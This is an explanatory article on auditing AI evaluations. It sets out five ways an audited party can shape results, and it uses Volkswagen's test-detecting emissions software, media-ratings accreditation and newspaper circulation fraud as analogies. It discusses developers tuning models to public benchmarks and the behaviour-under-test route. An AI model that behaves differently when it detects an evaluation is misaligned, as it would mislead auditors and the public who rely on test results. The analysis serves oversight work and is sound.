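# Third-party auditing of AI evaluations when the audited party can shape the results

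## How can an audited party shape the result of an independent audit?

In an audit, someone who did not produce a claim or measurement examines it against stated criteria. Accountants audit company books, inspectors audit airlines, and researchers and governments have proposed auditing artificial intelligence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes auditing as a structured process that checks an organisation's present or past behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. It reserves the term "third-party auditing" for work by an external and independent auditor, and says that such an auditor can help to verify a developer's claims only with sufficient information about the system. The audited company holds most of that information.

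AI audits often examine an evaluation, which is a test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. If an evaluation finds that a model solved 60 of 100 programming tasks, an auditor assesses whether that result is credible. Accreditation, by contrast, is a body's formal finding that a measurement service or an auditor meets the body's published standards. It covers an organisation and its methods rather than individual results, so an accredited laboratory can still report a wrong figure.

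Most companies test their own products. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, compared internal and outside testing in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It found that internal testing was more mature then, and noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material. But it judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because organisations may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. It said an independent audit needs criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

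### Who measures, and who checks the measurer

Television audience measurement separates the party being measured, the measurement service, and the auditor of that service. A broadcaster sells advertising time at a price that depends on how many people watch, so advertisers have good reason not to trust the broadcaster's own count. A separate ratings company, such as Nielsen in the United States, estimates the audience instead. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, arranges audits of the ratings company's methods and grants or withholds accreditation.

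An online platform that counts the advertisements it displays is both the company being measured and the one doing the measuring. It records each display on its own servers and sends the advertiser the count. An outside auditor can check the counting, but largely by reading records that the platform's engineers designed and maintain.

In AI, the developer is the party being measured. The evaluator may be a team inside the company, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a non-profit such as METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Almost no one audits these evaluators. Brundage and colleagues identified this gap in 2020 and wanted governments and civil society to hold AI auditors to account. They considered a licensing system but doubted it was feasible across a field with such varied methods. They left open whether the audited companies, the larger firms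 in the industry or taxpayers should pay.

### Five routes of influence

Whoever fills these roles, the audited party can affect the result at five points.

1. It can settle the *scope*, which is what the auditor gets to examine. A restaurant chain invites the hygiene inspector to the three branches that it has just refitted.
2. It can supply the *inputs*. A factory hands over its own accident log, and the auditor adds up the entries without a mistake, but nobody wrote down half the accidents.
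3. It can change its *behaviour under test*. A landlord heats the flat on the morning of the inspection and turns the boiler off after lunch.
4. It can influence the *choice and terms of the auditor*. A company asks four accounting firms how they would treat a doubtful sale and hires the one with the most convenient answer. If the company also pays the fee (an arrangement known as *auditee-pays*), it can decline to renew the contract next year.
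5. It can control *publication*. A food manufacturer commissions six studies of a product and releases two.

None of these routes requires a corrupt or incompetent auditor. The inspector in the warm flat reads the thermometer correctly. Some routes leave traces that a careful reader can find. NTIA called disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical, and that disclosure would show that the inspector visited three branches out of ninety. But a temperature reading doesn't show how the boiler was run that afternoon, so behaviour under test is the hardest of the five routes to spot from the finished report.

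### What an AI developer controls during a test

An evaluator of a commercial AI model often cannot obtain the model the way a vehicle inspector can buy a car, because the model stays on computers that the developer runs or rents. The evaluator typically works with *black-box access*, sending inputs and reading outputs.

The model itself is a set of *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, often many billions of them. The developer decides which version of the weights the evaluator tests, and two versions can be hard to tell apart from outside. The serving software loads the model, may add standing instructions to each question, and limits how much computing the model can use for an answer. Changing how the software does any of this can change the score even when the weights stay the same.

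The developer also controls the filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or replies. An evaluator needs them off to test whether the model is able to help with something dangerous, but on, in the same form that customers will face, to test what a customer could extract from it. The developer's servers hold the logs, which can include every question the evaluator asked, whereas the evaluator sees only its own side of the exchange. The developer decides when access begins, how many days remain before launch, and whether its engineers keep changing the model after the evaluator has finished.

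*Deeper access* means access to weights, training data, logs, internal documents or staff, in addition to outputs. The limits of an audit without it are easier to see in an older industry.

### The Volkswagen diesel case

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen's January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice describes the process in a statement of facts that the company accepted. The manufacturer sent the EPA a signed statement about the cars' emissions, its results on the published Federal Test Procedure, and a description of every device that adjusts the emission controls according to speed, temperature or similar readings. The EPA would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which is roughly a design element that weakens the emission controls in normal driving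 without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

The test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a fixed speed profile, or cycle. *How They Did It*, a study of the engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that the main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators standardise and publish these details so that an independent party can run the test fairly and openly, but this means the manufacturer also knows exactly what a test looks like.

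In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that it could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, and still attract enough buyers. So the engineers wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles used in emissions tests. Contag and colleagues found that it used readings such as elapsed time and distance travelled. The engine ran in a mode that met the standard when those readings matched a test, and with much weaker emission controls otherwise.

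In 2012 parts began to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that these cars were getting stuck in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that every car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, they added a check of the steering wheel's angle, since nobody steers on a dynamometer. A supervisor authorised the feature in about April 2013. Volkswagen then installed it in cars already on the road through a software update, which its employees described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

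The discovery came from outside the certification system. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving. The team's slides, by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), put the award at about $69,387. The researchers used a portable instrument the size of a couple of shoe boxes, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), and drove in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. Meanwhile the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, ran two of the three cars through the standard cycle in its own laboratory. The results below come from the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

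| Car, by type of NOx control | NOx on the laboratory cycle | NOx on the road, against the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-NOx trap (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, below the standard | 15 to 35 times |
| Urea injection (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, below the standard | 5 to 20 times |
| Urea injection (another maker) | No laboratory run | At or below the standard, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

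The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* later put the excess at up to 40 times the standard for cars with 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times for the 3.0-litre models. In September 2015 Volkswagen (2015) announced that the discrepancy involved about eleven million vehicles worldwide. US totals vary by date and source. DieselNet, a technical news site, counted 482,000, while the EPA's figure, which includes the 3.0-litre cars, is about 590,000. The plea agreement gives about 585,000.

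Certification missed Volkswagen's defeat device partly because manufacturers reported their own test results. Yacobucci (2015) pointed out in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, that manufacturers also ran the main programme of checks on cars after sale. The EPA did its own surveillance testing, but on only a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither programme detected a problem.

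More independence would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen, because its software produced a clean result for anyone who ran the published test cycle. California's regulator had no stake in Volkswagen's sales and tested the cars in its own building, but the cars still passed. Yacobucci noted that the European system relied more on government testing before sale, and it missed the software too. Regulators must have known about this kind of trick, because the EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s. It accused Volkswagen of using them in 1973 and makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998.

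Volkswagen employees learned of the road results in about March 2014 and spent more than a year offering regulators software fixes and false explanations, including driving patterns. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran further tests and threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions from supervisors, told California officials that some cars controlled emissions differently on the dynamometer. Uncovering the deception took an off-cycle measurement funded by a third party, a regulator able to block sales, and an employee who disobeyed. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

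Contag and colleagues showed what deeper access would have offered. They analyzed the engine computers' software rather than the exhaust, using technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts, and built a program to search for the Volkswagen device automatically. It flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software images. However, they already knew what kind of code they were looking for, and they describe checking complex software as a hard problem when the manufacturer wants to hide something.

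### Manipulation and influence without intent

Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive, but plenty of other cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, and for many of them nobody has shown an intent to deceive. Daniel Carder, who led the West Virginia centre, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by road emissions averaging three to four times the laboratory result over a trip. The third car in his team's study, a BMW, exceeded the standard about tenfold on hilly roads, yet Yacobucci cited it as evidence that a diesel could meet the American targets. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) summarised a later study that put diesel pollution 50 percent above what testing permits and blamed inadequacies in the tests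 themselves. This gap can arise without anyone deciding to cheat, because an engineering team with a limit to meet on a known cycle will naturally spend its effort on the speeds and temperatures in that cycle.

Some cases are ambiguous. *VW defeat devices*, a page by the ICCT, reports that in its tests of two Mercedes-Benz diesels, parts of the emission control weakened when the outside temperature dropped to around 12 °C. The ICCT called these "potential" defeat devices. That caution seems right, because weakening the controls in the cold might protect the engine or might exploit the fact that laboratories are warm. Exhaust measurements alone cannot show which, so an auditor would also need design documents and evidence of what the engineers intended.

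AI developers can drift the same way. Suppose a company knows that customers compare models by their scores on a famous public test, so its staff train the model heavily on similar problems. The score goes up, but the model's ability on other work may improve much less, even though nobody has lied. Test questions may also slip into the training data from the open internet (a fault called *contamination*) without any employee noticing.

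The error is just as large for a person relying on the result whether the company cheated or sincerely optimised for the test. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy, because fines and prosecutions deter cheating but do little about sincere optimisation. Varying the test can expose both. The West Virginia researchers did this when they tested the cars on the road, without knowing that there was any cheating software to find.

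## How does the accreditation of advertising metrics work?

The Media Rating Council (MRC) is an American non-profit that accredits ratings companies but doesn't measure audiences itself. Accounting firms audit each service for the MRC, and the MRC's members, who use the ratings to buy and sell advertising, then vote on whether to accredit it. Under the MRC's rules, an audited company has little say over who audits it, but much more over which products it submits and what the public learns.

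### The Harris hearings

In 1960 Oren Harris, chairman of the House committee on interstate and foreign commerce, opened an investigation into broadcast ratings. His public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Some companies had apparently been making up ratings without conducting surveys, according to *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*, a Barrett Media column by a former audit manager at the radio ratings company Arbitron.

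The industry set up the Broadcast Rating Council, as the MRC was first called, and the council's minimum standards took effect in March 1964, while the committee's hearings were still going on. Customers who jointly judge their suppliers can violate competition law, so the Justice Department reviewed the plan that July and found no violation. The committee reported in January 1966. George Ivie, who has run the MRC since 2000, quoted its conclusion to Congress in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009). The committee concluded that a ratings law would burden the federal government, and it doubted that such a law would accomplish more than effective self-regulation could.

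### One audit, step by step

Suppose a company that measures radio audiences wants accreditation. The procedure below comes from Ivie's testimony and the documents he attached to it. The Media Rating Council's current public description, *Audit and Accreditation Process*, matches it on the main points.

1. The company applies and discloses its method. It answers a questionnaire, hands over its procedure manuals and explains how it chooses a sample, collects data, edits them and calculates ratings. It must also tell the auditors about any breach of the standards that it already knows of.
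2. An accounting firm examines the operation, including any outside contractors. It tests the sample, the fieldwork, the accuracy of the meters or diaries, the data processing and the calculations. Its report can run to 400 pages. If the company objects to sharing a document, it must explain why in writing, and the MRC's staff and auditors may agree to give members only a general description of that material.
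3. The company replies, either in the report itself or in a separate letter. The Barrett Media columnist saw advance copies at Arbitron, met the auditors to dispute their findings and sometimes swore at them.
4. A sub-committee of members with an interest in radio reads the draft, questions the auditors, hears a recommendation from the MRC's staff and votes. Only representatives who attended the discussion should vote.
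5. The radio committee votes on that recommendation, and the executive director takes it to the board with his own assessment. If he disagrees with the committee, he must call a board meeting to discuss the difference.
6. The board, on which every voting member has a seat, makes the final decision. A successful company may print the MRC's double check mark on its product. It goes through another audit every year, and a material change of method brings a new review.

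The standards also guard against people who behave better when they expect a check. A ratings company must tell its interviewers that someone will check their work, but must try to keep the time, place and checker's identity secret. This protects against lazy interviewers, but less so against the company's managers, who know that an audit comes every year.

### Who hires the auditor, and who reads the report

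In 2009 Ernst & Young, Deloitte & Touche and PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out the audits under contract to the MRC, so a ratings company couldn't choose a lenient firm or threaten to replace a strict one. The company paid only the direct cost of its audit, and the MRC kept none of the money. The MRC was funded by members' dues of $12,500 a year, or half that for small organisations, so it lost no money by refusing accreditation. Nielsen and Arbitron could not join, because the MRC barred companies that produce ratings.

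Most of this still holds. According to Barrett Media, the MRC contracts with the auditors and dues provide all its operating funds, although the audited companies pay the auditors. The board has grown from about 115 seats to about 170. Companies that only supply measurements still cannot be members. This is still an auditee-pays system, but the audited company cannot hire or fire the auditor, and that power is what makes such systems worrying.

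The council is also close to its main auditor. Ernst & Young conducted every audit of a sample-based service in 2009, using a team that did no other work. Ivie had earlier been the Ernst & Young partner in charge of MRC audits. Such a team knows the field well and has little reason to fear Nielsen, but few outsiders can challenge its judgments.

AdExchanger's *The TV Industry Wants Accreditation. But Does It Want The MRC?* put the average cost of an audit at $100,000 to $200,000, and close to $1 million for the complex services trying to replace Nielsen. Scott McKinley, who runs the data-validation company Truthset, complained in the article that such prices protect rich incumbents. Ivie answered that the MRC tries to help small companies financially. The Arbitron columnist had an audit budget of around $2 million a year, but admits padding it and spending the surplus on market research,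 so the figure overstates what the audits cost. The budget did not include the two employees who worked only with the auditors.

Only the MRC's members, the accounting firm and the audited company may read the audit reports, and members sign a non-disclosure agreement. The reports remain unpublished, according to *MRC-accreditaties*, a page by CIM, the Belgian audience measurement body that joined the MRC in 2022. Under the policy that Ivie described, the MRC could announce a decision to grant, deny, suspend or withdraw accreditation, but needed the consent of both the company and the auditor to reveal the findings behind it. For example, the MRC withdrew accreditation from Nielsen's radio ratings in seven markets in 2025 without giving a reason, according to Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets*.

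Ivie defended the secrecy by arguing that publication could expose patented or proprietary techniques. A company would presumably also show the auditors less if it expected its methods to be published. Accredited companies must still disclose much to their customers, including response rates, the source of the sample, adjustments to the data and errors in published reports. The council members who read the full audit include advertisers and their agencies, who lose money if a count is too high. The audited company cannot hide a bad report from them, but an advertiser outside the council sees only the verdict.

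The MRC has become slightly more transparent since 2009. It announced in its list of decisions for April to June that the accreditation letters of all accredited services are now public (Media Rating Council, 2026). These letters give the exact scope of an approval, but not the auditor's findings.

### Refusals and suspensions

No law requires a measurement service to seek accreditation, or to stop selling its numbers if the MRC denies it accreditation. The MRC's power comes from the services' customers. PPC Land notes that buyers and sellers of advertising often write accreditation into their contracts.

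In 2004, Nielsen was replacing older measurement methods in large cities with local people meters, electronic devices that record what a household watches and who is watching. According to PPC Land, the MRC denied accreditation on 28 May after an audit that included a review by Ernst & Young, though it praised the underlying concept. Nielsen introduced the meters without accreditation in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that summer. The dispute reached Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but Ivie testified that no committee had asked the MRC to change its process and that the FTC had sent a supportive letter.

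In 2006 the MRC began work on a code of conduct for new products of this kind. The code, adopted in December 2008, covers any service that wants to replace its own "currency", the audience figures on which the industry bases its prices. The service should try to win accreditation before the launch. At a minimum it should complete an audit, let an MRC committee review it and disclose how the new method changes the numbers. But under the code the company may still launch whenever it likes. The Justice Department reviewed the plan as a voluntary one in 2008 and decided not to challenge it. By March 2009 Arbitron was selling radio ratings from its new Portable People Meter in markets where the device had no accreditation, and the rollout was why Ivie was testifying to Congress.

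The 2021 suspension had more effect. That May, the MRC found that Nielsen had been underreporting national television viewing, by an estimated 2 to 6 percent among adults aged 18 to 49, according to PPC Land. The Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), which represents television networks, calculated that undercounting by one ratings point was worth about $39 million in revenue. On 1 September, the MRC voted to suspend its accreditation of Nielsen's national and local television services.

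The networks began to look for alternatives, but advertisers who insisted on accreditation had no obvious replacement. Lafayette reported in *Media Rating Council Says Comscore Local and National TV Services Being Audited* that Comscore, one of Nielsen's larger rivals, was also unaccredited and had re-entered the process only that October. Comscore secured accreditation for national and local measurement in March 2024. According to Multichannel News' *Latest Media Rating Council*, a page of headlines, the suspension stayed in place as Nielsen prepared a new product because the MRC still had a list of "material non-compliance situations". Nielsen's national ratings later regained accreditation, while its local ratings remained unaccredited. The suspension hurt Nielsen by giving competitors an opening and leaving it with faults to correct before it could regain accreditation.

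The MRC can also warn a company publicly and leave its accreditation in place. It had accredited Nielsen's Big Data + Panel service, which combines a recruited panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions, in January 2025. Over the next six months the service's figures for viewers aged 25 to 54 averaged more than 10 percent below those of a year earlier. TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television Service* describes what followed. In September the MRC told Nielsen that keeping its accreditation depended on improvements in four areas:

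- an independent estimate of the population to which the ratings apply
- more accurate modelling of who is watching
- simpler weighting with smaller errors
- better representation of groups such as Spanish-speaking households.

The MRC later made these demands public, which went further than the policy of 2009 would have allowed without Nielsen's consent.

But the MRC acted slowly. In Marketing Brew's *Heading into upfronts, the accreditation of a major TV measurement product remains in limbo* (2026), two people familiar with the meetings said that members had put off a decision again in February because they were waiting for Nielsen's data on the effects of its planned changes. Nielsen expected to revise its modelling and weighting by April. TV Technology's *Nielsen Details Improvements to Audience Measurement Capabilities* (2026) lists revisions to both among the changes planned by 31 August.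 The head of the VAB said that the MRC's public update came ten months late and that every problem in it had been visible by May 2025. His members sell advertising and gain from higher counts, but the dates support him on the delay. Nielsen, the audited company, was also supplying the evidence for the decision, so it had some control over its timing.

A company can also leave the process or suspend it. VideoAmp, a competitor of Nielsen, stopped its audit in 2026, and Daily Research News Online's *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* (2026) reports that the company will reconsider in 2027. Nielsen's radio diary, in which people note what they listen to, began a six-month hiatus from accreditation in June 2026 while Nielsen expanded a digital version. The MRC lists the diary as unaudited and unaccredited during the hiatus, but Nielsen told clients they could keep trading on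 the diary's figures, according to Radio Ink's *Nielsen Audio Diary Goes On Six Month MRC Accreditation Hiatus* (2026).

In October 2026 the MRC revoked or denied accreditation for the Portable People Meter service, now a Nielsen product, in nearly two dozen markets. MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) notes that the device has also become integral to Nielsen's national television estimates, where it helps measure how many people are watching together.

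### When the audited company is also a member

The people who vote on Nielsen are its customers, and nearly all of them have money at stake. Television networks want high counts and advertisers want low ones. The MRC's code acknowledges these commercial interests and does not treat an ordinary subscription to a ratings service as a conflict of interest. The system relies on the two sides to check each other, but it can produce decisions that have little to do with accuracy. According to AdExchanger, a meeting about adding Amazon's streaming data to Nielsen's ratings ended without a vote once it was clear the motion would probably fail. Programmers complained that Nielsen had not offered them similar arrangements, while agencies objected to paying more for what they saw as inflated ratings.

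Google, Meta and Amazon are eligible for membership because they sell advertising, but they also count the advertising they sell. In early 2017, under pressure from advertisers, Facebook and YouTube said they would submit their advertising measurement to MRC audits. This was a gain, since nothing had obliged them to let outside accountants examine their counts. However, the bar on ratings companies had kept the audited party out of the council, whereas Barrett Media lists Google, Meta and Amazon as members that also have services under audit.

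The MRC handles conflicts of interest by having members recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a stake. Under its 2009 rules, such a member could still take part in the review meeting but could not vote, and the other participants learned of the interest before the meeting. A platform that is present can argue its case, and its rivals may hesitate to criticise it in front of its representatives. Barrett Media's later account describes a stricter practice, in which the three platforms read and vote on audits of other services but take no part in deliberations about their own.

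A member that recuses itself from its own case may still have a stake in related ones. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science sell advertisers outside checks on ads that run on Facebook and YouTube, and the MRC accredits those products too. Meta and Google have an obvious interest in how strict these checks are. The executive director decides, in consultation with the executive committee, whether that interest should bar them from voting. One vote among about 170 will rarely decide the outcome, although a company can hold several memberships. Members also read confidential reports on their competitors.

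MRC members also help write the standards. MediaPost's *An Industry Push For Ad Auction Transparency Standards* reports that Meta and Amazon joined the MRC group drafting disclosure rules for advertising auctions, while Google declined. Buyers are also represented on the MRC's executive committee, which includes members of the main American associations of advertisers and advertising agencies, according to Check My Ads (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry's self-regulators.

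The platforms' influence over scope matters more, I think, than their votes.

 

Accreditation covers a particular metric in a particular setting, never a whole company. Amazon's Sponsored Products service is accredited for clicks, while Amazon's separate buying platform gained accreditation in May 2026 for impressions, clicks and viewable impressions on Alexa devices. A display advertisement counts as a viewable impression only if at least half of its pixels were on screen for one continuous second. A company decides which of its products to submit, and an advertiser who sees the seal on one of them may assume it covers the rest.

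Google used its accreditation in this way when Adalytics, an advertising research firm, criticised its video advertising. A Google director quoted in Digiday answered that the MRC had accredited the company's viewability tools and its defences against invalid traffic, such as clicks by bots. Pinelli, a senior vice president at the MRC, described a much narrower scope in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council on TrueView skippable in-stream ads*, explaining that the accreditation for Google's skippable advertisements applied only to certain formats and one report. A separate accreditation for brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from harmful content, excluded the outside websites and apps where Google also places video advertisements. It also excluded parts of YouTube, including livestreams and YouTube Kids. Pinelli conceded that the council needed to be more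 explicit about such exclusions. At its members' request, the Media Rating Council (2025) has since published a chart of which platform formats are and are not accredited.

The outside check on a platform may also depend on the platform's own data. For YouTube, Google collects the viewing data and passes them to DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, which calculates and reports the results. The MRC audits both Google's part of this process and the outside company's, but Pinelli wrote that the MRC does not regard the result as direct independent measurement. Any gap in Google's records would carry over into the outside company's figures.

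### Documented procedures and live performance

Critics complain that accreditation tests whether a company follows its written procedures, but hardly tests whether its numbers are right. The wording of the seal partly supports this complaint. In a February letter to the research company MRI-Simmons, the Media Rating Council (2026) certified that the company's consumer study complied with three things: the MRC's minimum standards, the procedures in the company's answers to a questionnaire, and the procedures in its own manuals. The last two compare the company with its own description of itself. A company could pass both and still have a poor method, so any assurance that the method is sound has to come mostly from the minimum standards.

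In a case from early 2025, a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office cited an Adalytics report about advertisements on a website that hosted child sexual abuse material. The letter also quoted the MRC's rules on how verification companies should vet sites and handle illegal sources. Advertisers pay those companies to catch such placements, and some of the companies involved held MRC accreditation. The case shows why people worry that a company can have a documented vetting procedure and still fail to keep ads off such a site.

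The MRC's auditors test meters, fieldwork, data processing and calculations, and its committees also look at how a service performs. This is a good answer to the strongest version of the complaint, that the MRC only reads manuals. When the committees considered Arbitron's meters in 2009, they had figures on how many panel members aged 18 to 34 supplied usable data on an average day. The MRC also confirmed the undercount of 2021 and questioned the unusual falls in Nielsen's figures in 2025, neither of which it could have done from manuals alone. Auditors do have to judge a television rating largely by the method that produced it, because nobody knows the true size of the audience.

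A weaker version of the complaint still holds, because the audits are annual and rely heavily on information the service provides. Nielsen's Big Data + Panel service began to show its unexplained declines in the same half-year it received accreditation. The MRC noticed them through "various sources", including its own audit work, but did not set conditions until September, and advertisers and networks traded on the figures in the meantime.

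Standards also tend to arrive after the methods they govern. In 2018 the industry defined brand safety as requiring analysis of images, video and sound, but PPC Land reports that companies commonly sold simple keyword filters under that name for about seven years before the Media Rating Council (MRC) restricted the term. Similarly, *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) says that the council has audited machine learning systems under existing standards for several years, and acknowledges that some areas have no defined metrics or need specific minimum requirements. The council expects to complete dedicated standards in phases through early 2027, about two years after it accredited a national television service that uses machine learning to estimate who is watching.

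## What happened when measured companies could influence advertising metrics?

### Newsday and Hoy

American newspapers charge advertisers according to how many copies readers buy. Publishers, advertisers and agencies created the Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC) in 1914 to bring order to their competing claims, according to the American Journalism Review. Like the MRC, ABC had both buyers and sellers of advertising as members. Publishers certified their circulation to ABC twice a year, and ABC audited the figures annually. Between 2000 and 2004, managers at two Tribune Company newspapers, Long Island's Newsday and the Spanish-language Hoy, gave ABC false circulation figures.

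The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Former Employees and Contractors of Newsday and Hoy Plead Guilty* (2006) describes how managers overstated the number of paying subscribers and understated the number of copies returned unsold. They also enlisted distributors, including a family business that from April 2002 accepted up to 30,000 copies of Newsday every weekday. Newsday told ABC that retail outlets on Long Island had sold almost all of these copies, but sales at those outlets never exceeded 7,000. Newsday paid the business as though it had delivered every copy and recorded the payments as ordinary distribution costs.

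Besides examining the publisher's totals, ABC's auditors questioned distributors and asked for their records, but the distributors depended on Newsday for their income. According to the criminal complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Employees of Newsday and Hoy Arrested* (2005), Newsday's liaison to ABC, Edward Smith, gave distributors the auditors' interview questions in advance and told them how to answer. In January 2004, a New Jersey distributor was selling 3,000 copies of Hoy a day and reporting 6,000. The complaint alleged that Smith told him to fabricate records for the other 3,000 during ABC's audit. Smith later pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

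The allegations became public in February 2004, when four advertisers (three restaurants and a real estate firm) sued, according to MediaPost's *It's A Wrap, Newsday Publishes Final Chapter In Circ Scandal*. ABC reopened its audit, and Newsday's managers invited the auditors to watch the disputed copies being sold. Newsday therefore knew exactly when and where the test would take place, as Volkswagen did in its laboratory emissions tests. The managers stationed street sellers at more than 100 places around Long Island, then recruited bogus customers, many of them Newsday employees, to buy the papers for several days. The auditors saw people paying for newspapers but couldn't tell that Newsday had sent them.

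The scheme was exposed that summer. Newsday first admitted that it had exaggerated weekday circulation by 40,000 copies, or 7 percent, according to Slate (2004). ABC's re-audit put the excess at 97,783. MediaPost's *Long-Awaited Audit Shows Major Discrepancies In Newsday Circulation* reports that the auditors even telephoned individual subscribers, and found errors in subscriptions, single-copy sales and copies paid for by sponsors. Hoy had reported 92,604 daily copies in New York, but the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that ABC's final audit found 49,681.

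So once ABC had reason to distrust the paper, it could measure the fraud it had missed. ABC also recalled its earlier report on Newsday for the period ending September 2002, according to Editor & Publisher. It censured both papers, left their figures out of its semiannual report for a year and required audits every six months for two years.

Repaying advertisers and resolving the criminal inquiry cost far more than ABC's sanctions. Tribune set aside over $90 million to settle with hundreds of overcharged advertisers. By December 2007 the papers had repaid about $83 million, and they agreed to forfeit another $15 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newsday and Hoy Agree to Resolve Criminal Inquiry into Scheme to Defraud Newspaper Advertisers* (2007). They admitted the fraud, and in return the government did not prosecute them. Their reforms addressed the weaknesses the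 managers had exploited. The finance and circulation departments now had to prepare and verify circulation figures together, named senior officers had to vouch for the figures, and the papers had to test their distributors regularly in the field.

### Payments to Indian ratings households

Television channels can influence their ratings by bribing the households whose viewing is measured, even though they don't supply the data themselves. In India, the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC) estimates audiences from meters in a panel of homes. Each home stands for many others, so a few bribes can have a large effect. Suppose each panel home represents 5,000 households. A channel that pays 20 panel homes to leave it on gains 100,000 households in the ratings. An auditor who tests the meters and repeats the calculations will find nothing wrong, because the meters correctly record that the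 televisions are tuned to that channel.

In October 2020, Hansa Research, a BARC contractor that dealt with the panel homes, complained to the police that channels were bribing households in this way, according to Scroll.in's *Mumbai court permits police to withdraw TRP scam case against Arnab Goswami*. Mumbai police arrested more than a dozen people. The police accused the news channel Republic TV of tampering with its ratings to raise revenue, and later alleged that its editor-in-chief, Arnab Goswami, had colluded with BARC's former chief executive. They relied heavily on WhatsApp messages between the two men, according to ThePrint. Republic TV called the investigation a political vendetta.

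The allegation against BARC's former chief executive was more serious for the ratings than the bribes, because he had run the measurement service, but it never came to trial. The Enforcement Directorate, a national agency that investigates financial crime, examined the same affair and told the court in 2022 that it had found no evidence against Republic TV or its Hindi sister channel. The agency called the police's forensic report "superficial", according to Newslaundry (2024). Its charge sheet named 16 accused, but not Goswami, his company or any BARC official.

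In November 2023, Mumbai police asked to drop their case. The prosecutor said that continuing might not lead to a conviction, according to Bar and Bench's *Mumbai Court allows Police to withdraw TRP Scam case against Arnab Goswami*, and Hansa did not object. The court agreed on 6 March 2024, which ended the police case against Goswami and 21 others without a finding on whether anyone had rigged the ratings.

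There was still evidence that households had been paid. The Enforcement Directorate acknowledged some manipulation, and Newslaundry (2022) quotes its allegation of a "wider conspiracy" to induce panel homes to watch certain channels for money. BARC had filed police complaints in several states. In 2018 Hansa had accused five people of manipulating ratings in Gwalior, allegedly to favour a different channel, and Newslaundry's *There was a ‘TRP scam’ before Republic TV. What happened to it?* (2020) found that such earlier cases had produced no results. People close to the panel seem to have noticed the bribes several times, but proving who had paid them was much harder.

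### Google's video advertisements

In recent disputes, critics have mostly accused companies of citing audits that did not cover the product in question. One such dispute followed Adalytics's 2023 report on Google's video advertising. It concerned TrueView advertisements, which viewers can skip after a few seconds and which Google also places outside YouTube, through a network called Google Video Partners. Advertisers who think they are buying YouTube advertising may care a great deal about where their advertisements run. Google's video director, Marcus Renaud, replied that advertisers were in control and could clearly see where their advertisements had run, and that third parties had discredited the report's key findings. Some of the people Digiday interviewed did not think the choice was so clear.

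Google cited its MRC accreditation, but this settled little. Besides the exclusions already described, Pinelli of the MRC wrote that no outside company was accredited for brand safety on Google in any form. The outside companies' accredited reporting on Google's data also covered only YouTube, but some of them had begun to receive data from the partner network. The MRC expected them to keep those figures separate and label them as unaccredited, but was still working to confirm that they did.

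An advertiser could therefore receive figures that no MRC audit had covered, even though both the company reporting them and the platform they described were accredited. The MRC said so when Adalytics asked. Until then, a buyer would have had to read the formal accreditation letter to find this out, and the platform could choose whether to share it.

YouTube's accreditation could neither confirm nor refute Adalytics's claim about advertisements on other websites. Google would have needed evidence from the partner network to refute it.

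### Bots and the verification companies

Adalytics's next large dispute was with the companies that check for fraud. Much web traffic comes from bots, which are automated programs that load pages. Verification companies such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security sell tools to help advertisers avoid paying to show ads to bots. *Pre-bid* tools warn the buyer's software about bots before it bids for a place on a page, and *post-serve* tools examine the ad after it has appeared and subtract any bots from the count.

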